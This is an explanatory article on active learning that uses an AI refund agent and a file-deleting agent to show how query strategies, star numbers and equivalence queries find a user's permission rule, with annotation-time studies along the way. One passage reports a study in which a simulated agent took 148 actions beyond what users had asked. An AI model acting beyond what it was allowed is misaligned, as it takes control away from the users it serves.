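# Asking users about borderline cases to find where a rule begins and ends

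## What it means to learn a rule by asking about cases

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples someone will label for it instead of taking whatever labelled examples arrive. In the simplest form, the learner looks for a rule that sorts cases into two groups, such as actions a person would permit and actions they would forbid. The person may be able to judge any single case but be unable or unwilling to write the rule down, so the learner asks about cases and works out the rule from the answers. The number of answers it needs depends heavily on which cases it picks, and the useful cases are mostly close to the line between the two groups.

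Suppose an office uses an AI agent (an AI system that acts through software tools, here a payment system) to handle refunds. The agent works for one manager, the user, and must learn which refunds it may pay without asking. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division has launched agents of this kind. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that call for human oversight until confidence in the agent grows, but what counts as large differs from office to office.

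An agent could ask the user for the rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried something close to this with people who had no professional software background. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. An agent with a user like that gets many verdicts on individual refunds but no rule, so to stop asking, it has to infer the rule from those verdicts.

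### The vocabulary, on the refund example

The *concept* is the set of cases to which the rule applies. In this example, it is every refund the user would let the agent pay without asking. The *boundary* separates those refunds from all others. In the simplest version of the problem, only the amount matters and the user has a fixed limit. With a limit of $400, for example, the agent may pay $400 but not $401. A *hypothesis* is a candidate description of the concept, such as "pay anything up to $250". If the limit is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $1,023, there are 1,024 hypotheses, including a limit of $0, under which the agent must ask before paying any refund.

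The field calls whoever or whatever answers the learner's questions an *oracle*. Here the oracle is the user. The basic theory treats every answer as correct, but a user's yes is not always good evidence of what they want. In Yan's experiment, the simulated agent carried out 148 actions under the standing rules that went beyond what participants had asked it to do, and 133 of those followed a participant's own approval. The arithmetic below still assumes a user who never errs, because the effect of errors is easier to see once the error-free case is clear.

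The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that agree with all the answers so far. Before the first question, it contains all 1,024 limits. If the user allows a refund of $300, every limit below $300 drops out and 724 remain. If the user then refuses $600, every limit of $600 or more drops out, leaving 300 limits. The agent can now settle a request for $150 or $800 by itself, because all the remaining limits give the same answer. They differ only on amounts from $301 to $599. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, call such an area the region of uncertainty. A question about a case outside it rules out no hypotheses.

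### Where the cases come from

Learners differ in how much control they have over which cases the user labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares three arrangements, in order of increasing freedom. The learner with the least freedom relies on random sampling, so chance alone determines the cases. The refund agent would be in this position if the user ruled on a few of the day's requests, chosen at random, and the agent only watched.

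In pool-based active learning, the agent has a stock of real, unlabelled cases, such as last quarter's refund requests, and chooses which to show the user. One way to choose is uncertainty sampling, in which the agent asks about the cases its current classifier is least sure about. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named the method and gave a good reason to use it. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category and only 500 texts can be labelled, a random sample will usually contain no texts from the category, so it can't be used to train a classifier. When they sorted newswire headlines into topics, uncertainty sampling cut the number of labels needed for a given quality by a factor of up to 500.

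A learner has the most freedom when it can invent the cases it asks about. A question about whether a particular case belongs to the concept is called a *membership query*, and it is a synthesized query when the learner has invented the case. For example, a learner might ask "May I pay a refund of $437?" when no customer has asked for $437. Inventing cases helps when the existing ones leave gaps. If last quarter's requests include one for $380 and one for $425 but nothing in between, asking about those requests cannot establish that the limit is $400. However, invented cases may mean nothing to the person judging them. Lewis and Gale expected a teacher to find machine-made texts uninterpretable, and Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, foresaw trouble for a system that had to produce simulated X-rays of tumours. A bare dollar amount doesn't have this problem, but an invented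 refund request with a customer and a story may.

Angluin also studied questions about whole rules. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a rule and asks whether it is exactly right. The answer is either yes or a *counterexample*, a case that the proposed rule classifies wrongly. Suppose the agent proposes "pay anything up to $512" to a user whose limit is $400. The user might give $401 as a counterexample, which leaves 401 possible limits, from $0 to $400, or $512, which leaves 512, from $0 to $511. Angluin treats the choice of counterexample as arbitrary, so the agent cannot assume that it lies next to the boundary. To answer yes correctly, a user has to know that the proposed rule is right in every case, and Angluin doubted that human experts could answer such questions correctly.

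### Finding a $400 limit in ten questions

An agent that is allowed to make up amounts can use binary search, always asking about the amount that splits the remaining possible limits in half. For a user whose limit is $400, the search runs as follows.

| Question | "May I pay …?" | Answer | Limits still possible | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $512 | no | $0–$511 | 512 |
| 2 | $256 | yes | $256–$511 | 256 |
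| 3 | $384 | yes | $384–$511 | 128 |
| 4 | $448 | no | $384–$447 | 64 |
| 5 | $416 | no | $384–$415 | 32 |
| 6 | $400 | yes | $400–$415 | 16 |
| 7 | $408 | no | $400–$407 | 8 |
| 8 | $404 | no | $400–$403 | 4 |
| 9 | $402 | no | $400–$401 | 2 |
| 10 | $401 | no | $400 | 1 |

Ten yes-or-no questions can find the limit wherever it lies among the 1,024 possibilities, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Nine questions can't guarantee this, because their answers can come out in only 512 ways.

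Now let chance pick the ten amounts. Only two of the ten labels matter in the end, the largest amount that the user allowed and the smallest that the user refused, and the limit lies somewhere between them. To find how wide that interval is on average, treat the whole range as having length 1 and suppose the learner gets n labels. The chance that none of the n amounts falls within a distance t above the limit is (1 − t)ⁿ. Summing this over all distances t, which is an integral, gives the average distance from the limit up to the nearest labelled amount: about 1/(n + 1). The same holds below the limit, so the undecided interval has an average width of about 2/(n + 1). For ten labels that is 2/11 of $1,024, or $186. (The figure is for a limit well inside the range. A limit near either end has less room on one side, and the average over all possible limits is 2/(n + 2), or $171.)

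Learning then slows. An eleventh random label gives the agent new information only if the case falls inside the undecided interval, and the chance of that is about 18%. Cohn and colleagues make the general point that as the region of uncertainty shrinks, a random example is less likely to fall in it, and the efficiency of random sampling approaches zero. A learner that asks only about cases inside the region avoids this decline.

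Let ε (epsilon) be the fraction of the range that may remain undecided. After n halvings the fraction is 1/2ⁿ, so the agent needs log₂(1/ε) questions. With n random labels the fraction is 2/(n + 1), so the agent needs about 2/ε labels. For an ε of one in a thousand, that means 10 questions or roughly 2,000 random labels. Halving ε takes one more question or twice as many random labels. Theorists usually drop the constant factors and compare log(1/ε) with 1/ε. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives the example that where learning from random examples takes a million labels, binary search takes about 20.

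However, the agent's error is better measured by how many requests it affects than by dollars. If the agent settles on $350 and the true limit is $400, the harm depends on how many customers ask for something between $351 and $400. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta defines the distance between two thresholds as the probability that a new case falls between them. To reduce this distance, the agent should repeatedly halve the set of requests rather than the dollar range. It collects about 1/ε real requests, sorts them by amount and asks about the median one, then, depending on the answer, about the one a quarter or three quarters of the way up, and so on. It needs labels for only about log(1/ε) of these requests, and unlabelled requests take almost no effort to collect.

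Wang and Dughmi show that adding an unknown lower limit to a rule with an unknown upper limit can be enough to eliminate the logarithmic saving, even when the learner can make up its own cases.

### Origins

Programs were questioning their users before there was a theory of learning from queries. Angluin cites Shapiro's debugging system for the programming language Prolog, from the early 1980s, and a concept learner that Sammut and Banerji described in 1986. Theory at that time dealt mainly with examples that arrive by chance. Valiant's 1984 criterion, now called probably approximately correct learning, requires that a learner who sees random examples will, with high probability, find a rule that errs on only a small share of cases. Angluin replaced the random examples with an oracle that answers the learner's queries. Her 1987 work combined membership and equivalence queries and called a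 source that can answer both a minimally adequate teacher. Her 1988 paper compared six kinds of query and examined which concepts a learner could identify exactly with each. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, by Atlas, Cohn and colleagues, soon applied the idea to neural networks. In 1994, Cohn and colleagues published a full account of selective sampling. They observed that cases are often easy to collect but laborious to label, as with recorded speech, so their learner draws real cases freely and requests labels only for those in its region of uncertainty. In the same year, Lewis and Gale also used selective labelling, on a fixed collection of texts.

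### Two senses of "borderline"

A refund can be borderline because the agent cannot yet classify it, or because the user cannot. On the agent's first day, every refund is borderline for the agent, even a $20 one that the user would readily approve. Later, the user may well hesitate over a $90 refund for shoes that the customer has plainly worn, while an agent whose hypotheses involve only amounts is certain it may pay, because it has already seen the user allow $384.

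Machine learning makes a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the cases themselves and would remain. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how confusing the two affects a learner. They built artificial images for which they could calculate the exact probability of every label, so they could separate what a classifier had yet to learn from what was ambiguous for any classifier. A learner that chose images by epistemic uncertainty alone needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same mid-range performance than one that chose by overall uncertainty. That saving is probably close to the best case, since a real agent has no access to the exact probabilities and must estimate which kind of uncertainty it has. A hesitant user is also not quite the same as an ambiguous image,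 because the user may reach a firm answer after a minute's thought, or on learning how worn the shoes are.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that active learning gains most from disagreement about the label itself, rather than from a broad measure of uncertainty. For example, an agent may not know whether the refund limit is $410 or $900, but both limits permit a refund of $300, so asking about $300 will not help it choose between them.

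The two kinds of borderline case start far apart and tend to converge as the search goes on. In the table, questions 7 to 10 concern $408, $404, $402 and $401. Each is exactly as useful to the agent as the opening question, since each removes half of what remains. The user found the opening question easy, but these four require distinctions that hardly anyone has a reason to draw and that people are unlikely to draw the same way twice. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, state that the most informative examples are typically also the most prone to noise, and that a few badly placed wrong answers can mislead binary search. If the user carelessly says yes to $512, the agent discards every limit below that, hears nine truthful refusals in a row and settles on $512. None of the answers contradict each other, so the agent can't detect the mistake. A mistaken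 yes to $404 is much more likely, but would put the limit off by only four dollars. But late mistakes are this mild because the rule has only one number in it. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, observes that most guarantees for active learning assume both little noise and simple classes of rules. Both assumptions may fail for a manager who cares about worn shoes as well as amounts.

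## Estimating what a boundary will cost in questions and time

A manager who considers the condition of the shoes as well as the price has a more complicated rule than a single price limit. Learning it might take the refund agent a few extra questions or a thousand. The agent can often estimate the number before it starts asking, because the number depends mainly on which rules it has to treat as possible. Wrong answers add more questions, but the estimates here assume the user makes no mistakes.

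### The fewest questions that could suffice

The counting argument that ruled out nine questions for a single limit also gives a minimum number of questions for any class of rules. Each answer carries at most one bit, so q answers can distinguish at most 2^q hypotheses. A learner that must tell N hypotheses apart therefore needs at least log₂ N questions, however it chooses them.

The bound, log₂ N, grows slowly with the number of hypotheses N. Suppose the user has a separate whole-dollar limit for each of five product lines, each between $0 and $1,023. There are then 1,024⁵ hypotheses, more than a quadrillion, but the bound is only 50 questions, and five binary searches of ten questions each find all five limits.

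The same formula shows when the agent has to ask about every case. Suppose the agent describes each refund by ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the customer has a receipt, whether the item is worn and whether it was on sale, which gives 1,024 combinations. If the user might allow or refuse each combination independently of the others, there are 2^1,024 possible rules, so log₂ N is 1,024 and the agent has to ask about every combination. To ask fewer questions, it needs a reason to exclude most of those rules in advance.

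One such reason might be that each condition either disqualifies a refund by itself or doesn't matter at all. That leaves 2^10, or 1,024, possible rules and a lower bound of ten questions. Ten are also enough, because the agent can ask about ten refunds, each with exactly one of the conditions present, and every refusal identifies a disqualifying condition.

### One exception among 1,024 combinations

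Now suppose the user allows every combination except one, and the agent doesn't know which. There are again 1,024 hypotheses, one for each possible exception, so the lower bound is again ten questions. But in the worst case the agent needs 1,023.

Angluin proved this with an adversary argument. A hypothetical adversary answers the agent's questions but delays choosing the exception for as long as possible. The adversary keeps a list of the combinations that could still be the exception, at first all 1,024. Whenever the agent asks about a combination, the adversary says it is allowed and crosses it off. The answers stay consistent because any combination still on the list could be the exception. Each question removes at most one entry, and the agent can't know which combination is the exception while two entries remain, so it has to ask 1,023 questions.

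Real users do not behave like this, since they have a particular exception in mind. But an agent with a fixed strategy tries the combinations in the same order until it gets a no, and for any order there is an honest user whose exception comes last. If all the combinations are equally likely to be the exception, the agent still needs about 512 questions on average, because the answer to most of its questions is very likely to be yes. A question that splits the hypotheses in half yields one bit, whereas the first question here has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of a yes and yields, on average, about a hundredth of a bit.

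Proposing complete rules of the same form doesn't help either. If the agent asks "Is this combination your one exception?", the adversary can say no and give that same combination as the counterexample, which again rules out only that combination. But asking the user to name a refused combination ends the search at once.

Angluin's proof also covers any set of possible rules in which every pair has the same allowed cases in common. Suppose the user allows all refunds up to $50 and also allows larger ones for exactly one of the firm's 200 regular customers. Any two of the 200 possible rules have only the refunds up to $50 in common. A question about a larger refund can therefore confirm or eliminate just one customer, and the agent may need 199 questions to find the right one.

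The agent needs fewer questions if it can accept an approximately correct rule. Each added condition doubles the number of questions needed to identify a single exception exactly, but Angluin showed that the number of random labelled examples needed for a fixed accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of conditions. An exception that has not turned up in a long random sample is probably rare, so a rule that leaves it out will seldom be wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on the exception. Even one wrong refund a year may be too many if the customer is under investigation for fraud.

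### The star number

One class of 1,024 rules can require 10 questions and another 1,023, so the number of rules is a poor basis for a budget. Theorists have proposed many better measures, and *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) lists eight for finite classes alone. The most useful for pool-based learning is the star number, which *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced. It measures how severe the problem of the single exception can be for a class of rules.

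The star number is the size of the largest set of cases in which any single case could be the only exception to one fixed hypothesis, called the centre. Any hypothesis in the class can serve as the centre. For each case in the set, the class must contain another hypothesis that disagrees with the centre on that case and agrees with it on the rest of the set. If the centre is true, a learner must ask about every case in the set to be certain about all of them, because answers about the other cases in the set can't rule out an exception at the one it skipped.

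For a single limit, the star number is 2. If the centre is a limit of $400, a limit of $399 disagrees with it only about a refund of $400, and a limit of $401 only about a refund of $401, so those two refunds form a suitable set. A $300 refund can't be added, because any limit that refuses $300 also refuses $400. For the rule with exactly one excepted combination, the star number is 1,023, which is also the number of questions in Angluin's argument.

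Hanneke and Yang proved that the star number determines whether choosing cases from a pool reduces the number of labels as sharply as binary search does. If s is the star number and ε is the error the learner may leave, the number of labels needed in the worst case is, up to constant factors, at least the smaller of s and 1/ε and at most s × log(1/ε). When s is finite, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. When s is infinite, it grows with 1/ε, as it does for a learner that labels cases at random.

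A method that Hegedűs published in 1995 shows why a finite star number is enough. In each round, the learner works out how the majority of the remaining hypotheses label each case in the pool. It then asks about at most s cases, chosen so that if every answer matches the majority, at most one labelling of the whole pool remains and the search ends. Any answer that goes against the majority rules out at least half the remaining hypotheses. When the limit could be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $1,023, this is binary search with one unnecessary question per round. In the first round, 513 of the 1,024 hypotheses allow $511, and exactly half refuse $512. If the learner counts that tie as a refusal, it asks about both amounts. A yes to $511 and a no to $512 fix the limit at $511, and any other answers leave at most 512 possible limits.

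Many ordinary kinds of rule have an infinite star number. Hanneke and Yang show this for intervals, rectangles, and straight-line boundaries in two or more dimensions. In an interval rule, the user allows amounts between an unknown lower limit and an unknown upper limit. The interval can be so narrow that it contains only one case from the pool, and that case might be any of them.

A little prior knowledge can remove the difficulty. If the interval must cover at least a fraction w of the range, the star number is only about 2/w. Suppose the agent knows that the user's band contains at least 102 of the 1,024 whole-dollar amounts. It can ask about $101, $203, $305 and so on in steps of $102, and one of those ten amounts must lie inside the band. The lower end is less than one step below the first yes, so finding it takes at most seven more questions. Finding the upper end takes at most ten.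 The total is at most 27 questions, while any method needs at least 19 in the worst case to distinguish the 426,426 possible bands.

Researchers still use the star number for newer problems. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) considers a learner that must be accurate on several populations of cases at once, such as an agent that applies one refund policy at several branch offices with different customers. If the answers are error-free, about s × log(k/ε) labels suffice for k populations, so going from two offices to twenty adds little to the number of labels needed.

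### When inventing cases pays

All of this applies to a learner that chooses from real cases. Wang and Dughmi found that the effect of letting the learner invent cases depends on the shape of the rule.

Suppose the user weighs the amount of a refund against the number of days since the purchase. On a chart of dollars against days, a straight line separates the allowed refunds from the refused ones, but the agent doesn't know its slope or position. If last quarter's requests happen to lie along an outward-bulging curve, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. The agent therefore can't rule out that the user refuses only that request. It must again search for a single exception, and if it can ask only about requests in the pool, it needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε.

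An agent that can invent refunds can avoid this problem by asking about points off the curve. If the user allows three invented refunds, they must also allow every refund inside the triangle between them, because no straight line separates a point inside a triangle from all three corners. Wang and Dughmi use this fact in a procedure that chooses a central point and draws two axes through it, so that each of the four quarters contains a fixed share of the undecided requests. The answers to a fixed number of questions about invented requests then settle a fixed share of the undecided ones, and the agent repeats the procedure on the rest. The number of questions is proportional to log(1/ε), which is exponentially fewer than the agent needs when it can ask only about requests in the pool.

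Inventing cases doesn't give comparable help with an interval. If the user allows only a narrow band of amounts, every amount outside it gets the same refusal, whether a customer asked for it or the agent made it up. There is no off-curve point to ask about, so the agent has to keep trying amounts until one falls inside the band.

The poor result for straight lines is a worst case, and many pools require fewer labels. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) cites earlier work on cases spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. If the boundary passes through the middle of the cloud, a pool-based learner needs only about d × log(1/ε) labels, where d is the number of measurements that describe each case. An agent may therefore have little reason to invent requests if its past ones are well scattered and the user allows about as many as they refuse.

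Theorists do not yet have a counterpart to the star number for learners that invent cases. Wang and Dughmi tried a natural extension of it, but found a class of rules for which the extended measure is 2 and learning is still slow. They conjecture that learning is exponentially fast exactly when some constant number of questions can always halve the remaining possibilities. They also show that this pattern can fail for finite classes, using a construction that resembles the following case. A user refuses refunds in one of ten product lines when certain conditions from a list of ten are present, and allows every refund in the other nine lines. The agent asks about a refund with all ten conditions present in each line until the user refuses one, then tests the conditions one by one in that line. It needs at most 19 questions to decide among about 10,000 hypotheses. But if the user refuses none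 of the first four refunds, 60% of those hypotheses are still possible. An agent that used this slow start to estimate the total number of questions would overestimate it.

### Finding the first member of a rare class

The trouble with narrow intervals arises whenever a user refuses only a small fraction p of all requests. The agent may get only approvals for a long time, and until the first refusal it has almost no idea where the boundary lies. A random sample of r requests contains p × r refusals on average, so finding the first takes about 1/p requests. If the user refuses 1% of requests, that is 100 on average, but the agent has a 37% chance of finding none in the first 100 and needs 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If p is smaller than the allowed error ε, the agent can stop looking, because a rule that approves everything is accurate enough.

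Diakonikolas and colleagues worked out how this number of labels combines with the number needed to place the boundary. They studied cases described by d measurements that follow a bell-shaped distribution, with linear boundaries that may lie far from its centre. For a learner that can only ask about cases in a pool, the two numbers multiply, so it needs on the order of d/p labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. With fewer, it will probably still make more than half as many errors as a learner that approves everything, unless the pool's size grows exponentially with d.

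The two factors multiply because random cases in many dimensions have very little in common. Finding one refused request barely helps the agent find the next, since no other request in the pool closely resembles the first. The second and third refusals therefore each take roughly another 1/p questions. The average of the refused requests points clearly towards the refused region only after about d refusals.

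A learner that can invent cases pays for the search only once. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about 1/p questions, or 1/ε if that is fewer, plus a number proportional to d and to a power of log(1/ε). With 20 measurements and a refusal rate of 1%, the pool-based cost is on the order of 20 × 100 = 2,000 labels. The other learner pays about 100 for the search and then a modest multiple of 20. (These are orders of magnitude, because the formulas leave out constants.)

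The learner can avoid even the single search if someone gives it a few members of the rare class. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the 1/p term then disappears. A manager who can remember two or three refunds they turned down last year may save the agent a hundred questions or more. If the agent knows in which direction refusals lie, it can also get one immediately by asking about an extreme case, such as a refund of $1 million. Extreme cases work in the error-free theory, but Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that even a tiny amount of noise in the answers far from ordinary cases can make them useless.

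### From questions to minutes

People take longer over some cases than others, and active learning tends to pick the slow ones. So far we have assumed that every question takes the same time. Most experiments also ignore the difference, because they simulate the person by looking up each answer in a data set that is already labeled.

Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017), in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, compared a simulation with real people on the same task, which was to mark medical problems, treatments and lab tests in sentences from clinical notes so that a program could learn to find them. In the simulation, choosing sentences by both uncertainty and variety beat choosing them at random, with an F-measure of 0.713 against 0.696 after about 7,200 words. The F-measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many items the program finds with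 how many of its finds are right. Two nurses then did the task for 120 minutes with each method, using a pool of 16,338 sentences.

| | Sentences marked | Seconds per sentence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse, random | 655 | 11 | 0.680 |
| First nurse, chosen | 232 | 31 | 0.666 |
| Second nurse, random | 651 | 11 | 0.682 |
| Second nurse, chosen | 240 | 30 | 0.691 |

With active learning, the program did about as well with little more than a third as many labeled sentences. But each chosen sentence took nearly three times as long to label, so on average the nurses saved no time. The chosen sentences took longer mostly because they averaged 27 words, while the random ones averaged 11 or 12. The nurses also read them more slowly, at about 54 words a minute instead of 62 to 68. With only two nurses, the small differences in the final scores mean little. Both nurses also labeled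 the random sentences first, so any benefit from practice should have favored active learning.

*How well does active learning actually work?* (Baldridge and Palmer, 2009) had found earlier that the result depends on who is answering. Two linguists, one an expert on the Mayan language Uspanteko and the other new to it, labelled the parts of its words. Each went through 56 rounds of 60 clauses, divided among sequential clauses, random clauses and clauses the program was unsure about, with and without label suggestions from the program. Without suggestions, choosing uncertain clauses instead of random ones reduced the program's error by about 6% for the expert and 7% for the newcomer over equal amounts of working time. With suggestions, the newcomer did about 9% worse on uncertain clauses than on random ones. Baldridge and Palmer think a person who trusts the program is most easily misled on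 the clauses it is unsure about.

Uncertain clauses also produced worse labels. Without suggestions, the expert's agreement with an existing annotation of the texts fell from 70% on random clauses to 61% on uncertain ones, and the newcomer's from 74% to 60%. Some of the expert's disagreements were deliberate, because her analysis of the language now differed from the one in the annotation, but that does not explain the newcomer's drop.

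Other studies disagree about whether active learning reduces annotators' work. In *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012) trained a classifier on handwritten digits that reached 96% accuracy with 2,020 chosen labels, compared with 4,020 random ones. But they found no saving when they turned to marking names in text and measured the work done by real annotators, and they left active learning out of the annotation software they were building. Tomanek and Hahn (2010), in *Annotation Time Stamps*, also studied marking names, and found that active learning still beat random selection when they measured time, though by less than when they counted words. The most favourable figure comes from *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2008), which reported that active learning took 77% fewer hours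 than random selection to reach 96.5% accuracy in labelling parts of speech. Those hours were estimated with a model of annotation time, so the figure is weaker evidence than measured times would be.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Choosing cases saves time when it reduces the number of labels by a larger factor than it increases the time per label. In the digits experiment the number of labels fell by half, so the saving would disappear if the chosen digits took twice as long to judge. The nurses' sentences took almost three times as long, and the reduction in labels barely made up for it. The margin is much larger for a single refund limit, where 10 chosen questions replace about 2,000 random labels. At 11 seconds each, the random labels would take about six hours, so the 10 chosen questions would have to average over half an hour each to take as long.

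### A time budget for the refund agent

This first estimate assumes that the manager needs 30 seconds per question, about as long as the nurses needed for a chosen sentence. The table shows the questions and time needed for the agent to find each rule discussed above exactly. The ten conditions are yes-or-no facts about a refund, and the last column assumes the worst case.

| What the user's rule might be | Lower bound (log₂ N) | Questions needed | Time |
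|---|---|---|---|
| One limit | 10 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Any of ten conditions may disqualify a refund by itself | 10 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| A band of at least 102 amounts | 19 | 27 at most | 14 minutes |
| A separate limit for each of five product lines | 50 | 50 | 25 minutes |
| One excepted combination of the ten conditions | 10 | 1,023 | 8½ hours |
| Any rule at all about the ten conditions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 8½ hours |

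Thirty seconds per question is probably too high an estimate for finding the single exception, since nearly all of those questions would be easy ones to which the manager says yes. At 11 seconds each, they would still take over three hours. Searching for a rare class also involves easy questions. If the manager refuses 1% of requests, the agent can expect to find the first refusal after about 18 minutes, and it should allow 55 minutes to be 95% sure of finding one.

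A manager can answer 30 questions in 15 minutes. Twenty are enough to find the limit and the ten disqualifying conditions. If the agent used the other ten to search for a single excepted combination, it would have about a 1% chance of finding it, so it would do better to ask the manager directly about any refunds they remember refusing.

The 30-second figure comes from people marking up text. A yes-or-no verdict on a refund may be much quicker, or slower if the manager has to look up the order. The figure also leaves out the time the manager loses by interrupting other work. Clancy and colleagues found that annotation times vary widely and are hard to predict, and Baldridge and Palmer's expert averaged 4.1 seconds per word part while the newcomer averaged 8.0. The agent can time the manager's first few answers and recalculate the budget from those.

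## Asking the user to confirm a whole rule

Showing the manager a whole rule, such as "I will pay any refund up to $400", may prompt them to mention an exception that the agent would otherwise need hundreds of questions to find. This is more useful than asking about a single case when many possible exceptions remain and each is unlikely. A single case works better when the agent knows exactly what it is unsure of. If it has narrowed the limit to $400 or $401, it should ask about $401.

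Showing the user a rule is an equivalence query in the theory, but the agent doesn't have to phrase it as a question. Angluin points out that Shapiro's Prolog debugger relied on the same kind of information, because it assumed that someone would eventually notice a faulty program's error and report the case. An agent can also collect counterexamples by acting on its current rule until the user objects, but some of them will be refunds it should not have paid.

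### Majority vote

How much a counterexample reveals depends on the rule the agent proposed. In the earlier example with 1,024 possible refund limits, if the agent proposes "pay anything up to $1,023", the user may object to a refund of exactly $1,023, which rules out only that one limit. An agent that started there and lowered the limit by $1 each time could need 1,023 proposals. If it proposes "pay anything up to $511" instead, any counterexample rules out at least half of the limits.

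In Angluin's general version of this strategy, the agent builds the proposed rule by taking a majority vote of the remaining hypotheses on each case, counting a tie as a refusal. As in Hegedűs's method, any answer that goes against the majority removes at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the agent needs at most log₂ N proposals for N hypotheses.

This only works if the agent may propose a rule that is not among its hypotheses. Suppose again that the user allows every combination of ten conditions except one. Each combination is allowed by all but one of the 1,024 hypotheses, so the majority rule allows everything. The agent knows this rule is wrong, but proposing it is useful because the only counterexample the user can give is the exception. The search therefore ends after one proposal. If every proposal had to have exactly one exception, the search might take 1,023 proposals.

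Majority vote is hard to use in practice. The obvious way to compute it requires listing every remaining hypothesis, which Angluin considers infeasible for most domains. The majority rule may also be too long to show to a user.

### Why proposals alone are not enough

Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that limiting the length of proposals can greatly increase the number a learner needs. The proof covers rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are an "or" of "and" conditions, such as "delete a file if it is a duplicate and has a backup, or if it is empty". If a learner may propose only DNF rules of reasonable length, then for some users the number of proposals it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of conditions. The result does not depend on any unproved assumption about what computers can do efficiently.

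The proof uses what Angluin calls approximate fingerprints. For any rule the learner might propose, there is a case on which it disagrees with almost all the rules the user could have in mind. If the user gives that case as the counterexample, it eliminates the proposed rule and very few others.

Such a case exists because every DNF rule of moderate length either permits some file that meets only a few of the conditions or refuses some file that meets most of them. Angluin chose the set of possible user rules so that nearly all of them refuse the first kind of file and permit the second. Learning the user's answer about that file therefore eliminates only a small fraction of the remaining rules. Proposing the majority vote of the remaining rules would avoid this, but that vote can't be written as a short DNF rule. The same paper proves a similar result for finite automata, which can describe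 rules about sequences of actions.

### Learning a deletion permission from both kinds of question

Proposing a whole rule works much better when the agent can also ask about single cases. Angluin's 1988 algorithm uses both kinds of question to learn monotone DNF rules, which contain no negations, so meeting an extra condition can never turn a permission into a refusal.

Suppose the office agent also clears out shared folders. It checks four conditions for each file: whether the agent made it ("own"), whether the job it belongs to is finished ("finished"), whether it has a backup ("backed up"), and whether nobody has opened it for a year ("unopened"). The agent has to discover that the user would let it clear out two kinds of file: its own files from finished jobs, and backed-up files that nobody has opened for a year.

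The agent starts with a rule that permits no deletions and asks the user whether that rule is exactly right. The user replies with a file they would let it delete. The agent lists the conditions this file meets, drops one, and asks whether the user would also let it delete a file that meets only the others. If the user says yes, the agent leaves the condition out for good, and if the user says no, it puts the condition back. Once it has tried dropping each condition, it adds the remaining combination to its rule and asks the user to confirm the new rule.

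| Question | What the agent shows | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule: delete nothing | No. Counterexample: own, finished, backed up | Start shrinking |
| 2 | File: finished, backed up | No | "Own" stays |
| 3 | File: own, backed up | No | "Finished" stays |
| 4 | File: own, finished | Yes | "Backed up" goes |
| 5 | Rule: own and finished | No. Counterexample: own, backed up, unopened | Start shrinking |
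| 6 | File: backed up, unopened | Yes | "Own" goes |
| 7 | File: unopened | No | "Backed up" stays |
| 8 | File: backed up | No | "Unopened" stays |
| 9 | Rule: own and finished, or backed up and unopened | Yes | Finished |

The agent needs to try each condition only once. The user refused a finished, backed-up file that the agent had not made, so under a monotone rule they would also refuse it if it were not backed up.

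The trace takes three proposals and six questions about single files. In general, if the user's rule has m permitted combinations and there are n conditions, the algorithm needs at most m + 1 proposals and m × n questions about cases. Here those limits are three and eight, and asking about all 16 possible combinations would not have taken much longer. With 20 conditions and two permitted combinations, the limits are three proposals and 40 questions, but there are over a million possible combinations.

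The algorithm's mistakes are also the safer kind. The user has approved every combination in the agent's rule, so if those approvals were right and the user's rule is monotone, the agent never deletes a file it should have kept. Its only mistake is to ask about some files unnecessarily until it has finished learning.

This result depends on counterexamples. Angluin constructs a class of rules to show this. One version has 20 conditions arranged in ten pairs. The user permits any file that meets both conditions of at least one pair, or that meets every condition in a particular set containing one condition from each pair. There are 1,024 possible sets. The agent may need 1,023 questions if the user answers proposals with only yes or no, but it needs at most 12 proposals and 220 questions about cases if the user gives counterexamples.

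### Random cases instead of a final yes

Question 9 is the weak point of the trace because the user has to confirm all 16 combinations at once. Angluin's 1988 paper offers a substitute that Knobe and Knobe had already used in a 1976 method for learning grammars. The agent picks random cases from those it will meet in use and asks the user about each one. The first answer that contradicts the rule serves as the counterexample. If enough answers in a row agree with the rule, the agent accepts it.

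Let ε be the largest share of cases on which the agent may be wrong, and δ (delta) the largest acceptable chance of accepting a rule that is wrong more often than that. If a rule is wrong on more than ε of all cases, the chance of finding no errors in q random cases is less than (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). To work out how many answers are enough for a single check, the agent could set e^(−εq) equal to δ and solve for q.

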